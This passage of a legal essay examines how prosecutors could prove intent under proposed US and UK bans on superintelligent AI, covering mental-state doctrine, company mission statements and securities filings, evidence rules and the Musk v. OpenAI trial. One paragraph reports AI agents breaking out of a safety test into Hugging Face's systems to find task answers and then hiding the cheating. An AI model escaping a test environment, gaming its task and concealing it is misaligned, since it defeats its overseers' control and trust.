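The Court reasoned that many Americans own guns innocently, so merely having one doesn't put a person on notice of strict regulation. It also doubted that Congress would expose people to such a severe penalty without proof of a guilty mind.

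Prosecutors would probably answer by citing the public-welfare offenses, regulatory crimes for which courts require less proof of a guilty mind. In *United States v. Balint* (1922), the Court allowed the prosecution of men who sold narcotics without the required form, even if they did not know that the drugs were narcotics. In *United States v. Freed* (1971), it held that a man with unregistered hand grenades did not have to know that they were unregistered, since hardly anyone would be surprised to learn that owning grenades isn't innocent. A prosecutor would argue that frontier AI is more like a grenade than a rifle, because few organizations can build it and all of them would have heard of the ban.

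I think this argument is weaker than it looks, because even Freed knew he had grenades, while the lab would say it did not know what it had. A general model with a hidden ability to automate research is much more like Staples' rifle, and the maximum sentence would be twice as long as the one Staples faced.

Naming recklessness in the bill probably makes convictions easier. If the statute didn't specify a mental state, a court following *Staples* would likely require knowledge of the trait. The court would have little reason to raise the standard if Congress had explicitly chosen recklessness, which is lower.

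But courts sometimes extend a mental state requirement to parts of an offense that the wording does not clearly cover. *Ruan v. United States* (2022) involved two doctors convicted of unlawfully prescribing opioids and other controlled drugs. The statute punished anyone who "knowingly or intentionally" distributed such drugs, "except as authorized". Everyone agreed that the doctors meant to write the prescriptions. The Supreme Court held that once a defendant produces evidence of authorization, the government must also prove that the defendant knew or intended that the prescriptions were unauthorized. The Court rejected a standard based on what a reasonable doctor would have believed, but added that a jury can more easily reject a claimed belief the more unreasonable it is.

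Ruan would matter after the pause, when the same training run could be legal or criminal depending on a company's charter. Suppose a chartered lab honestly thinks its approval covers an upgraded model, but the department disagrees. If a court extended the bill's recklessness standard to authorization, as the Supreme Court extended the knowledge standard in Ruan, the lab would be guilty only if it had been aware of a substantial risk that the approval did not cover the model.

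### The case for strict liability

Congress could avoid these arguments by stating explicitly that no mental state is required. A prosecutor would then need to prove only that the company had the model and that the model had the trait. The prosecutor would not have to find the memo, establish who read it, or explain what its author meant by "superintelligence".

Strict liability would also give developers a strong reason to find out what their models can do, because ignorance would not protect them. *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, a 1980 paper by the economist Steven Shavell, argues that a negligence rule encourages people to take precautions but doesn't discourage them from doing a dangerous thing often, as long as they are careful each time. Strict liability discourages carelessness and also gives people a reason to do the dangerous thing less often. This suits a ban, because its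 supporters want less frontier training, however carefully the labs do it.

Developers cannot reliably predict what a model will be able to do. They find some abilities only after training, and users find others after release by connecting the model to new tools or prompting it better. Suppose each new model from a careful lab has a 5 percent chance (an invented figure) of having a banned trait that the lab neither wanted nor foresaw. After ten models, the chance that the lab has committed at least one crime is about 40 percent. A supporter of the ban could fairly reply that a frontier lab shouldn't train ten models, but that doesn't answer the concern for a university group whose small model turns out to be unusually good at finding security flaws.

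The bans on possession and funding make the problem worse. Thousands of people may have downloaded an openly released model. If a researcher then showed that it could automate AI research, all of them would immediately possess a banned system. Under strict liability, they would all be guilty, and pension funds that had invested in the developer might be too. Prosecutors would presumably leave most of these people alone, but a criminal law should not depend so heavily on their restraint.

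Strict liability may be unconstitutional for serious federal crimes. In *United States v. Wulff* (1985), a federal appeals court held that a felony conviction for selling parts of protected birds was unconstitutional without proof of a guilty mind, even though the maximum sentence was only two years. Another appeals court disagreed the next year, but by then Congress had added the word "knowingly" to the statute.

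The *Model Penal Code* suggests a compromise. It generally reduces a strict-liability offense to a "violation", for which nobody goes to prison. Under this approach, the government could order a surprised developer to shut down the model, and could fine it or withdraw its charter, without proving any mental state. Prison would require at least recklessness. I find this the most reasonable arrangement, but it would have to leave out withdrawing the charter, because dissolving a company is hard to reverse and would punish its employees and shareholders for something that perhaps nobody there could have foreseen.

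### Proving what the developer knew

Except where liability is strict, a prosecutor enforcing a capability-based ban still needs evidence about the developer's state of mind, but can mostly ignore mission statements and look at test reports, incident logs and user complaints. These are usually better evidence because they are dated, concern a particular model, and were written by people with little reason to exaggerate.

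After some incidents, a company's awareness of the risk is almost beyond dispute. When announcing the bill, Sanders referred to an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that more than a thousand of OpenAI's agents broke out of a safety test and into Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers to a task they had been set, then tried to hide their cheating. Whatever OpenAI knew beforehand, once it learned of this it could hardly deny that its agents could hack and deceive. In the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the sponsors cite companies' admissions that they had lost control of their systems. A prosecutor could use such admissions as evidence that a company was aware of the risk.

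More often the tests will be ambiguous. A model might do well on research exercises that take an hour and fail at projects that take a month. The lab's managers may know every score and still disagree about whether the model can "greatly accelerate" research. Under Staples, the accused must know the relevant facts but not that they meet the legal definition, so knowing the scores might be enough. But "greatly" is a matter of degree, and a jury may find it hard to separate what the managers knew about the model from how they interpreted the word. A numerical threshold on a specified test would remove most of this difficulty, though developers could then train their models to score just below it.

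### The example company under the US bill

Violating the pause would be the simplest charge to prove. If the example company used more than 10^25 operations to train a model while the pause was in force, its planning documents would show that it knew the size of the run, and prosecutors would not need the memo or the mission statement.

The precursor charge would depend on how far the automation team had got. If the company already uses a model that designs and runs AI experiments by itself, it is deploying a banned system internally, and the team's progress reports would prove that the company knew. If the team has not succeeded, there may be no system with the trait and so no completed offense. Prosecutors would then need to charge an attempt, if the final law covers attempts as the summary said it would. The team's aim would matter again for that charge, but only its aim of automating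 research, which its plans state openly.

The memo would matter mainly if a court required awareness that the trait could lead to superintelligence. A court that followed the Code would also have to consider the argument that scientific discoveries justified the risk, but would probably give it little weight where Congress had banned the trait outright.

The choice of mental state has the greatest effect when nobody was aiming at the trait. Suppose that the company builds a model for chemists, and the finished model turns out to be able to carry out AI research unaided. These are the likely results under three versions of the ban:

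| What happened | Knowledge required | Recklessness required | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent tests missed the ability, and nobody suspected it | Not guilty | Not guilty | Guilty |
| A tester warned that the model might have the ability, and managers released it without checking | Probably not guilty | Probably guilty | Guilty |
| A user demonstrated the ability, and the company kept the model running | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty |
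| A user demonstrated the ability, and the company shut the model down that day | Probably not guilty | Probably not guilty | Guilty for the earlier period |

Drafters need to address the last case even if they require knowledge or recklessness, because the company knowingly possesses a banned system for at least a few hours, and deleting it at once could destroy evidence that regulators need. The Code's general rule on possession offers a partial template. Under that rule, someone who did not knowingly acquire a thing possesses it only once they have been aware of their control over it for long enough to have got rid of it. The company did knowingly acquire its model, so the rule as written would not protect it, but a statute could give developers a similar period, starting when they learn of the trait, to report the model and shut it down.

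## Mission statements, investor pitches and securities filings

The example company's only reference to superintelligence is in an internal memo. Several real developers have announced it as a goal on their websites, some under the chief executive's name. If a ban required proof of purpose, prosecutors would probably start with these statements. Some would be strong evidence, but others use the word to mean something else, or describe a risk instead of an aim.

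### What developers say they are building

Safe Superintelligence Inc. has made the plainest statement of intent. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded the company with two others in June 2024, and its launch page described a lab with "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". A company that plans no other product would struggle to argue later that it meant to build only a chatbot.

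In January 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in a blog post, *Reflections*, that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI and was beginning "to turn our aim beyond that, to superintelligence". In June, he wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that OpenAI was, before anything else, "a superintelligence research company".

Mark Zuckerberg moved Meta's AI work into a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, at the end of June 2025. A month later he wrote that developing superintelligence was "now in sight" and that Meta wanted to bring everyone "personal superintelligence", by which he meant an assistant that knows its user well and helps with the user's own goals. In November Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, announced a team to pursue "humanist superintelligence". He wanted the team to build systems for particular problems, such as medical diagnosis, rather than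 an unlimited system that acts on its own.

Other statements refer only to AGI. In its April 2018 Charter, OpenAI says it will "attempt to directly build safe and beneficial AGI", which it defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The Charter never mentions superintelligence, but reporters at the time took it as a declaration of intent. The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) concluded that OpenAI wanted to make machines smarter than people.

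Google DeepMind's stated mission is to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity. That doesn't support ControlAI's claim that the company says it is building superintelligence. An AGI safety paper the lab published in April 2025 comes closer to supporting it. The paper concerns systems at least as good as 99 percent of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks.

Anthropic mostly avoids both terms. According to Contrary Research, the company's board may put profit second to its mission of ensuring that "transformative AI helps people and society flourish". SpaceX, which acquired Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026, describes its goal in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) as "a truth-seeking artificial intelligence that advances scientific discovery". That is very close to the example company's "general AI for science".

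OpenAI changed its wording in 2026, but apparently not its goal. On April 26, Altman published a new set of principles. Demystify's *OpenAI Rewrote Its Charter for a World That Already Changed* (2026) counted two mentions of AGI in them, compared with 12 in the Charter. It also noted that OpenAI had dropped a promise to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first. Heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) found the new text more focused on the present. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit*, a page that was online in June, still gave the company's mission as ensuring "that AGI benefits all of humanity".

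A prosecutor would have to compare each statement with the statute's definition, because the terms companies use may not match it. A system that fits the Charter's definition of AGI would probably also meet the US bill's test of beating humans in most domains or tasks. A system that only diagnosed disease would fail that test, even if it beat every doctor and Microsoft called it superintelligence. Neither system would count under the British draft unless it could also overpower bodies such as the army or the police.

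### What they tell investors

Companies also describe their plans to investors, and the law treats those statements more strictly. Before an American company first sells shares to the public, it must file a registration statement, Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The form contains goals (what the company is trying to do), forecasts (what it expects to happen) and risk factors (what might go wrong). SEC rules require companies to disclose the important risk factors.

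SpaceX's filing consists mostly of goals and forecasts. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Joins Battle for Control of $26.5 Trillion AI Market* (2026) reported that the company estimates its potential market at $28.5 trillion, with AI accounting for 93 percent. Most of the AI portion, $22.7 trillion, is business software. SpaceX forecasts that its next models will "scale toward multiple trillions of parameters", which could bring a "step change" in reasoning. It argues that companies that integrate their models and chips well are "best positioned to win the AI race". Neither the glossary nor the opening description of the AI business mentions AGI or superintelligence.

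A prosecutor might be more interested in one of SpaceX's smaller goals than in its mission. SpaceX is developing a platform called Macrohard, which it hopes will "create a fully AI-operated software company". If the AI-operated company wrote AI software, the platform might well count as automated AI research, which is a precursor under both bills.

Anthropic made its S-1 public on October 26, 2026, and the risk factors attracted the most attention. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that they run to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's offering documents. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the warning that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", a concern the company says exists even "within our organization". Anthropic also tells investors that its models "write a large and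 growing share of our code and increasingly perform our research".

That last statement appears in a risk factor, but it describes something already happening. According to SmarterX, Anthropic reported earlier in 2026, in an article called *When AI builds itself*, that Claude writes more than 80 percent of the code the company merges into its own software. Anthropic also reported, according to SmarterX, that its engineers produced about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

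It is less clear whether Anthropic presents recursive self-improvement to investors as a danger or as a plan. *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026), a Chinese summary by Huxiu, lists it among the risk factors. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a close reading of the filing by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, concludes that the core business plan is "closing the loop", his term for the same process, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. The two accounts are compatible, because a company can warn investors about the dangers of its own plan. But a risk factor alone would show only that Anthropic knew of the danger, while a business plan would show that it was aiming at self-improvement.

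Meta has given its investors a more ambiguous account. On an earnings call in October 2025, Zuckerberg defended the company's heavy spending on data centers by saying that Meta would be ideally positioned if superintelligence came soon. If it took longer, he said, the extra computing power would speed up Meta's existing business. By this account, the investment serves two purposes, so buying the chips doesn't prove which outcome Meta wants.

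OpenAI titled its March 2025 announcement of a $40 billion investment *New funding to build towards AGI*, which names AGI as a goal. The company has also submitted a draft S-1, but confidentially, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*.

OpenAI's contracts with Microsoft change who owns what once OpenAI reaches AGI. The Information reported in December 2024 that one agreement counted AGI as reached when OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profit. Under revised terms from October 2025, an independent panel would have to verify any OpenAI announcement that it had reached AGI. The revision also left Microsoft free to pursue AGI without OpenAI, and Suleyman announced his superintelligence team nine days later. Such contracts show that both companies thought AGI likely enough to bargain over, but not that either was trying to build it, since companies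 also write contracts to cover events they don't intend to cause.

### How a company's words reach a jury

In a press release announcing the bill from Sanders and Casar, Sen. Bernie Sanders's office quoted promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause under certain conditions, and accused all three of doing nothing to back them up. A prosecutor who wanted to use such statements in court would have to follow the rules of evidence.

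In an American trial, a statement made outside the courtroom is generally hearsay if someone offers it to prove that it is true, and the jury usually may not hear it. Federal Rule of Evidence 801(d)(2) makes an exception for an opposing party's own statements. Against a company, this covers:

- statements that the company made or adopted
- statements by anyone it authorized to speak on the subject
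- statements by its employees about matters within the scope of their jobs, if they still worked there at the time

The prosecution could therefore show the jury OpenAI's Charter, Altman's blog posts and Anthropic's S-1, each in a case against the company concerned. The speaker doesn't need first-hand knowledge, so Zuckerberg's claim that superintelligence was in sight would be admissible against Meta even if he was guessing. But the prosecution would need the documents themselves, because Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1 would be hearsay. The jury would have to decide for itself whether "closing the loop" is Anthropic's plan.

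The requirement that the employee still work at the company when making the statement can exclude some of the most quotable evidence. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned on September 8, 2026. He wrote on X that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", according to State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026). The rule would not admit the post against OpenAI, which he had left long before. Whether it would admit the post against Anthropic might depend on whether he wrote it before his resignation took effect. The prosecution could still call him to testify about what he saw at work, but he could not simply guess at what his employers wanted.

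If the defendant is an individual, the prosecution must connect the company's words to that person. A mission page is not an engineer's own statement just because the engineer works for the company. A registration statement is more useful against the company's leaders. The chief executive, the finance chief and most of the directors must sign it, so the prosecution could argue that each signer adopted its contents.

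A defendant usually can't use rule 801(d)(2) to introduce its own statements. But rule 803(3), a hearsay exception, covers statements of a speaker's intention at the time, so the example company might be able to show the jury its mission statement. If the prosecution quoted only part of a sentence, such as "superintelligence" without the "safe" before it, the company could also insist on the rest under rule 106. A promise to build something only if it proves safe raises separate questions.

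The First Amendment is unlikely to keep such statements out of evidence. In *Wisconsin v. Mitchell* (1993), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors may use a defendant's speech to prove intent, even if the speech itself is lawful.

A judge can still exclude relevant evidence if the risk of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its probative value. A defense lawyer would make that argument about the phrase "existential risks to humanity", which could frighten a jury without showing what the company was trying to build. Even when the judge admits a statement, the jury may give it very little weight. A website slogan is weaker evidence than a signed filing, even if both are admitted under the same rule.

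### Slogans, recruitment and vague words

Developers have reasons to talk about superintelligence whether or not they are trying to build it. The word attracts researchers who want to work on the hardest problem in the field and investors who want a share of the largest possible market. In 2025 Meta was offering some researchers pay packages worth more than $100 million, and the name "Meta Superintelligence Labs" was better for recruiting them than a name that mentioned only chatbots would have been.

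In securities law, puffery is praise or optimism so vague that a reasonable investor wouldn't rely on it, and courts dismiss fraud claims based on it. SpaceX's hope to "win the AI race" probably qualifies. But the doctrine concerns whether investors were entitled to rely on a statement, not whether the speaker meant it. A chief executive who promises to "change the world" can sincerely mean it, even though no court would let a shareholder sue over the phrase. "One goal and one product" describes what the company will and won't do, so it isn't puffery.

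A more serious problem is that the definition of AGI keeps changing. OpenAI's Charter defines it by economically valuable work. *Our vision for the future of AGI*, an OpenAI page from 2024 or earlier, instead uses "generally smarter than humans". The company's contract with Microsoft reportedly used profit, which has no fixed relation to intelligence. A defense lawyer could ask which of these the company was aiming at, and a profit target alone wouldn't show intent to build superintelligence.

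US authorities have also accused companies and founders of exaggerating their AI. In March 2024 the SEC announced a settlement with the investment adviser Delphia, which had claimed to use AI to analyze its clients' data but could not do so. Delphia paid a $225,000 penalty. In April 2025 federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, with fraud. They alleged that he had raised more than $42 million by telling investors that AI completed the app's purchases, when contract workers did it by hand.

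These cases show that claims about AI can be false even when investors' money depends on them. But the false claims were about what a product could already do, not what its maker was trying to build. Saniger may well have wanted an app that worked as he described. The cases suggest that companies overstate their progress, and a developer that overstates its progress toward superintelligence may still be trying to build it.

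Even a sincere statement of purpose applies to a company as a whole, while a criminal charge concerns particular activities. Large developers run many projects, and their own accounts suggest that these are hard to separate. OpenAI wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that safety and capabilities often have to advance together, and that its best safety work came from its most capable models. A prosecutor who proved that OpenAI wanted superintelligence would still have to prove that a particular training run served that aim rather than a product or a safety experiment.

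All of these statements also date from before any ban, when building superintelligence was legal. A prosecutor could use them as evidence of what a company wanted later, but the company could reply that it gave up that goal when the law changed. A jury would probably not believe this if the company had kept the same team, budget and research plan and changed only the name.

### The cost of a false filing

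Companies have much more to lose from a false registration statement than from a false slogan. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if the statement misstates or omits something important, and the company is liable even if the mistake was innocent. Directors and underwriters can avoid liability only by showing that they took reasonable care. Anyone who willfully includes a falsehood can go to prison for up to five years.

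People can also be liable for lying about what they intend. In the English case *Edgington v Fitzmaurice* (1885), directors invited the public to lend money to their company, saying it would pay for building work and new vans, when they really wanted it to pay pressing debts. The court held them liable for deceit, and Lord Justice Bowen remarked that the state of a man's mind is "as much a fact as the state of his digestion". American courts also accept that a false statement of present intention can be fraud.

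If prosecutors quoted a developer's statement to investors that it was building superintelligence, the developer could accept the statement and lose much of its defense that it lacked intent, or deny ever having that aim and risk a shareholder lawsuit. It would face this dilemma only if the claim was specific and important, but a claim about a company's main goal would usually be both.

Fear of liability seems to change what companies say. *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (Wang, Reuters, 2026) reports that SpaceX's filing was far more cautious than Musk's public remarks. The company warned that its plans for data centers in space and settlements on Mars relied on unproven technology. But a company can be cautious about its chances of success and still state its aims, as SpaceX does when it says it intends to put data centers in orbit.

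A 1995 federal law shields many forecasts and other forward-looking statements from investors' lawsuits if the company adds meaningful warnings, though it excludes initial public offerings. Courts may still excuse a forecast in a prospectus if specific warnings accompany it. Neither protection would keep a forecast out of a criminal trial under a superintelligence ban. But the standard warning that results may differ would weaken the forecast as evidence of what the company knew, because the company openly admitted it wasn't sure.

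Liability also makes risk factors weaker evidence than they look. Investors can sue a company for leaving out a danger, but hardly ever for describing one too vividly, so lawyers have a strong reason to list everything. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* joked about how lawyers would handle the end of civilization as a risk factor, and a few weeks later Anthropic's lawyers had to write such a warning. The warning shows that Anthropic knew people took the risk seriously, including some of its own staff. It doesn't establish how likely the company thought the risk was, or that any particular model carried it.

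Securities law can also discourage companies from talking at all. When Anthropic announced its confidential draft filing on June 1, 2026, it cited an SEC rule that allows only a bare notice, and it disclosed almost nothing else. A company preparing to sell shares has to be careful about promoting itself, so if it suddenly makes fewer ambitious statements, it may be following its lawyers' advice rather than changing its aim. A ban would give developers another reason to choose their words carefully.

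### What the statements could prove

The table applies these points to the main statements, on the assumption that the speaker's words count as the company's:

| Statement | What kind of statement it is | What it would help to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence: "one goal and one product" | Goal | Purpose, with no other product to explain the work |
| Altman: turning "our aim" to superintelligence | Goal | Purpose, if budgets and research plans match |
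| OpenAI's Charter: to build AGI | Goal | Purpose, if the statute's definition covers that kind of AGI |
| Suleyman: "humanist superintelligence" | Goal | Purpose only if the planned systems are general, which his description suggests they are not |
| Zuckerberg: superintelligence is "now in sight" | Forecast | Awareness that the work could lead there |
| Anthropic: models "increasingly perform our research" | Present fact in a risk factor | Knowledge that a precursor may already exist |
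| Anthropic: "existential risks to humanity" | Risk factor | Awareness of a general danger |
| Microsoft and OpenAI: terms that apply once AGI exists | Contract term | Awareness that AGI was possible, but not an aim |
| SpaceX: "truth-seeking" AI and the "AI race" | Mission and puffery | Neither purpose nor awareness |

Anthropic's remark about its research is the least dramatic of these, but probably the most useful to a prosecutor under either 2026 bill. Under the US bill, a prosecutor could use it to show that the company knew its models had a banned trait, at least if the models "greatly accelerate" AI research. Under the British draft, it would be good initial evidence for a charge of automating research. If the filing also presents self-improvement as the business plan, as Mowshowitz believes, the company would have announced an aim that the draft treats as an aim to facilitate superintelligence.

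The example company's mission statement belongs in the last row. But if the company went public and told investors in its S-1 that its growth depended on AI systems that could improve themselves, that statement would be better evidence than the memo. The chief executive and most of the directors would have signed the filing, so nobody would need to find out who wrote it or whether anyone had read it.

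## Musk v. OpenAI: internal documents as evidence of aims

A prosecutor can use a memo like the example company's only if it leaves the company's files. Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in 2026, is the fullest public example of an AI company's private papers reaching a court. The suit concerned a charity, not a ban on any kind of AI, and the jury never decided what OpenAI's founders had intended. But the judge had to decide whether emails and a private journal were enough evidence of intent to justify a trial.

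### The claims and the verdict

Musk founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015 with Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others, and gave it about $38 million between 2016 and 2020. In August 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in a federal court in California, alleging that they had turned the charity into a profit-making business while assuring him that they wouldn't. His claims included fraud, unjust enrichment and breach of charitable trust, which means using a gift for a purpose other than the one the donor set. He also accused Microsoft, which had invested billions in OpenAI, of helping.

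In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's restructuring while the case went on. She thought it a "toss-up" whether a charitable trust existed, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. In January 2026 she refused OpenAI's request to end the case without a trial. She explains why in *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (FindLaw), quoting many of the documents Musk's lawyers had obtained.

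The jury heard three weeks of evidence but had to decide only two claims against OpenAI and its founders, for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. The fraud claims, in which the founders' honesty mattered most, did not go to the jury. On May 18 the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and they did not go beyond the first question on the verdict form, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). The verdict was advisory, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states (Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*).

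The deadline depended largely on when Musk knew, or should have known, what OpenAI was doing. So the jury probably considered only Musk's state of mind in reaching its verdict. Altman sent him draft terms for a for-profit arm in August 2018, and Musk did not reply. In September 2020 Musk wrote publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft".

### The evidence about the charity

On September 20, 2017, during an argument about who would control OpenAI, Musk told the other founders by email to "go do something on your own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit". Altman answered the next day that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!"

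Brockman was less enthusiastic in his private files, which Musk's side calls a diary. That September he wrote that this was the only chance "to get out from Elon" and asked himself what would "take me to $1B". On November 6, after he and Altman had reassured Musk again, he discussed the company's future with Sutskever and wrote that "we truly want the b-corp", a for-profit company with a social mission. He added that he "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie".

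Fortune (2026) called these notes the most damaging evidence in the case. Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff said the January ruling confirmed that OpenAI's leaders had given "knowingly false assurances", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*. In their request to end the case, OpenAI (2025) and its founders argued that they had made no misrepresentation Musk could sue over, and that he had not justifiably relied on what they told him.

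Gonzalez Rogers wrote that the notes "could be read to suggest that Brockman intended to deceive". At that stage she had to draw reasonable inferences in Musk's favor, so she was deciding only that a jury could read them that way. But someone who writes that he can't say he is committed, because it would be a lie, may be deciding not to say it. The notes became damaging to Brockman because of what he told Musk around the same time. By his own account, he and Sutskever had said that they wanted to raise money within the nonprofit, and in January 2018 he was still telling Musk that OpenAI would try its best to remain a nonprofit.

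A second entry, in which Brockman wrote that it would be "wrong to steal the non-profit from him", is harder to interpret. Musk's lawyer told the jury that Altman and Brockman "stole a charity" (The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*). At trial Brockman testified that he and Sutskever had considered removing Musk from the board and decided against it. Lopatto (2026), reporting on the testimony, connected the entry to that decision. But Brockman's next words were about converting to a b-corp without Musk, so he probably had both the board seat and the profits in mind.

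OpenAI replied publicly, in *The truth Elon left out* (2026), that Musk had quoted selectively. It compared a line from Musk's filing, that he wanted the organization to stay "essentially philanthropic", with a longer record of the same 2017 conversation. In that record, he talked about moving from a nonprofit to a b-corp or an ordinary corporation. The longer record weakens Musk's account of his own position more than it explains Brockman's notes. The comparison also shows how much a short quotation can leave out, and OpenAI was choosing its excerpts too.

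In March 2018 Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, read about OpenAI's commercial plans and wondered in an email whether "the big OpenAI donors are aware of these plans". Scott was guessing about the donors, so his email proves little about what OpenAI intended, but it is better evidence of what Microsoft suspected. Gonzalez Rogers found enough evidence for a jury to decide whether Microsoft had "actual knowledge" of wrongdoing, and not just a vague suspicion.

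Even with these documents, the trial depended heavily on the witnesses. A reporter who had followed the first two weeks had seen no conclusive evidence, and Gonzalez Rogers said the case came down to "who the jurors are going to believe" (Bloomberg Government's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026)).

### The evidence about building AGI

None of this would help much to prove that OpenAI was trying to build AGI, let alone superintelligence, because a founder could want to make a billion dollars from chatbots alone. The evidence about AGI was separate and much plainer, and the two sides hardly disagreed about it. Gonzalez Rogers treated it as undisputed that the founders wanted "someone other than Google" to develop AGI, and that by 2017 they feared building it would take more capital than donors would give.

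Emails that OpenAI has published show that in June 2017 Musk wanted the cheapest way to make sure that computing power was "not a constraint". A month later Sutskever wrote that spending on hardware would have to grow exponentially each year, but that "AGI can ultimately be built with less than $10B in hardware". Under a ban on AGI, Sutskever's email would be excellent evidence for the prosecution, since it states a goal, a belief that the goal was achievable and an estimated cost. OpenAI published it because it helped its defense against Musk by explaining why a charity might need investors.

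A developer working under a ban would not volunteer such an email. The trial's closest example of a concealed aim came from Brockman, who testified that when Musk left OpenAI in 2018, Musk said he would start a rival AGI project inside Tesla and keep it secret because "the shareholders wouldn't like it" (techyes' *Open AI’s direct examination of Brockman is pretty sedate so far* (2026)). If Musk did say this, Tesla's official plans might have mentioned only self-driving cars, and the main evidence of the real aim would be the memory of someone he later sued. A jury might believe Brockman, but it would want written evidence.

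### How private papers reach a court

An American company must start keeping relevant records once it reasonably expects a lawsuit. Its lawyers usually send staff a "litigation hold", an instruction not to delete anything on the subject. If the company carelessly loses emails it can't replace, the judge can order measures to repair the harm. The judge may also tell jurors to presume that the emails would have hurt the company's case, but only if the company meant to keep them from the other side.

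In discovery, each side of a civil case can demand documents that are relevant and proportionate to what is at stake. Lawyers can also question witnesses under oath before the trial. A company questioned this way must choose someone to answer on its behalf. Musk's lawyers used such testimony to establish that OpenAI had moved "substantially all" of the nonprofit's intellectual property into the for-profit arm.

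A journal can be subject to discovery even if its author never meant anyone to read it. After the excerpts came out, authors and newspapers suing OpenAI over copyright also demanded Brockman's journal. OpenAI objected in February 2026 that this would be a "severe invasion of privacy", according to Law360. Privacy concerns may persuade a judge to narrow a request, but they do not automatically block it.

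Federal prosecutors enforcing a ban would obtain documents through a grand jury subpoena, which orders a company to hand them over, or a search warrant, rather than through civil discovery. To get a warrant, they must persuade a judge they have probable cause to expect evidence of a crime and describe what agents may take. Regulators often need less justification. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950) that an agency may demand records simply to satisfy itself that a company is obeying the law.

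A company cannot invoke the right against self-incrimination to avoid handing over documents, but an individual sometimes can, because handing over a document amounts to admitting that it exists and is genuine. A warrant requires no such admission, since agents find and take the document themselves. Prosecutors in a criminal case would therefore probably use a warrant to get a personal journal.

Legal privilege keeps some documents out of evidence. It protects confidential communications with a lawyer made to get legal advice. Copying a lawyer on a research plan does not make the plan privileged. A request for advice on hiding a banned project from inspectors wouldn't be privileged either, because privilege does not cover communications that further a crime.

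Finally, whoever offers a document must authenticate it by producing enough evidence for a jury to find that it is what they say it is. This is usually easy if the author admits writing it, and Musk's lawyers questioned Brockman about his notes before the trial. Anyone offering the example company's memo would need to rely on computer records. These might show whose account created the file and who opened it, neither of which is clear from the memo itself.

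### Inspection under the UK bill

ControlAI's draft of the British bill would give the state quicker access to the same papers. Under clause 25, the Home Secretary could send inspectors, without a judge's approval, to a developer subject to the bill's monitoring duties or to anyone reasonably suspected of the main offenses. Inspectors could enter business premises, copy records and require explanations. Anyone who failed to comply without reasonable excuse could go to prison for up to two years.

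They could also operate and test the company's AI systems, which Musk's lawyers had little reason to do. They could forbid the company from watching the tests or keeping detailed results, presumably to stop it from training its models to pass. If a ban defines superintelligence by what a system can do, the tests may matter more than the emails.

Clause 27 would let the Home Secretary order a company, by notice, to keep specified data, systems or equipment that may be relevant to an investigation or to any other function under the bill. A notice could cover a half-trained model as well as a folder of memos. But the duty would begin only when the notice arrived, whereas the American duty begins when a company expects a lawsuit. A company that deleted its messages every month would not breach clause 27 by deleting them the day before the notice arrived.

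The draft is weaker on safeguards. Inspectors need only "have regard" to protecting legally privileged information, though English courts would probably not read that as overriding the privilege. Clause 37 allows prosecutors to use whatever inspectors obtain, apparently including explanations staff had to give. That could conflict with *Saunders v United Kingdom* (1996), in which the European Court of Human Rights found a trial unfair because prosecutors had relied on answers the defendant was legally compelled to give. The objection does not apply in the same way to documents that already existed.

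Clause 37 would also limit the use of the material to enforcing the bill, so a copyright plaintiff could not get a founder's journal from the inspectors. Inspectors could not enter a private home, so the police would have to retrieve a journal kept on a laptop there.

### Roadmaps, budgets and bonuses

Musk's case was about promises, so emails and notes were the natural evidence. A prosecutor trying to show what a company was building would want its plans. The table gives invented examples of what such plans might contain:

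| Record | Version that suggests superintelligence | Version that fits an ordinary product |
|---|---|---|
| Research roadmap | AI takes over all research by one date and surpasses experts in every field by another | A larger model each year |
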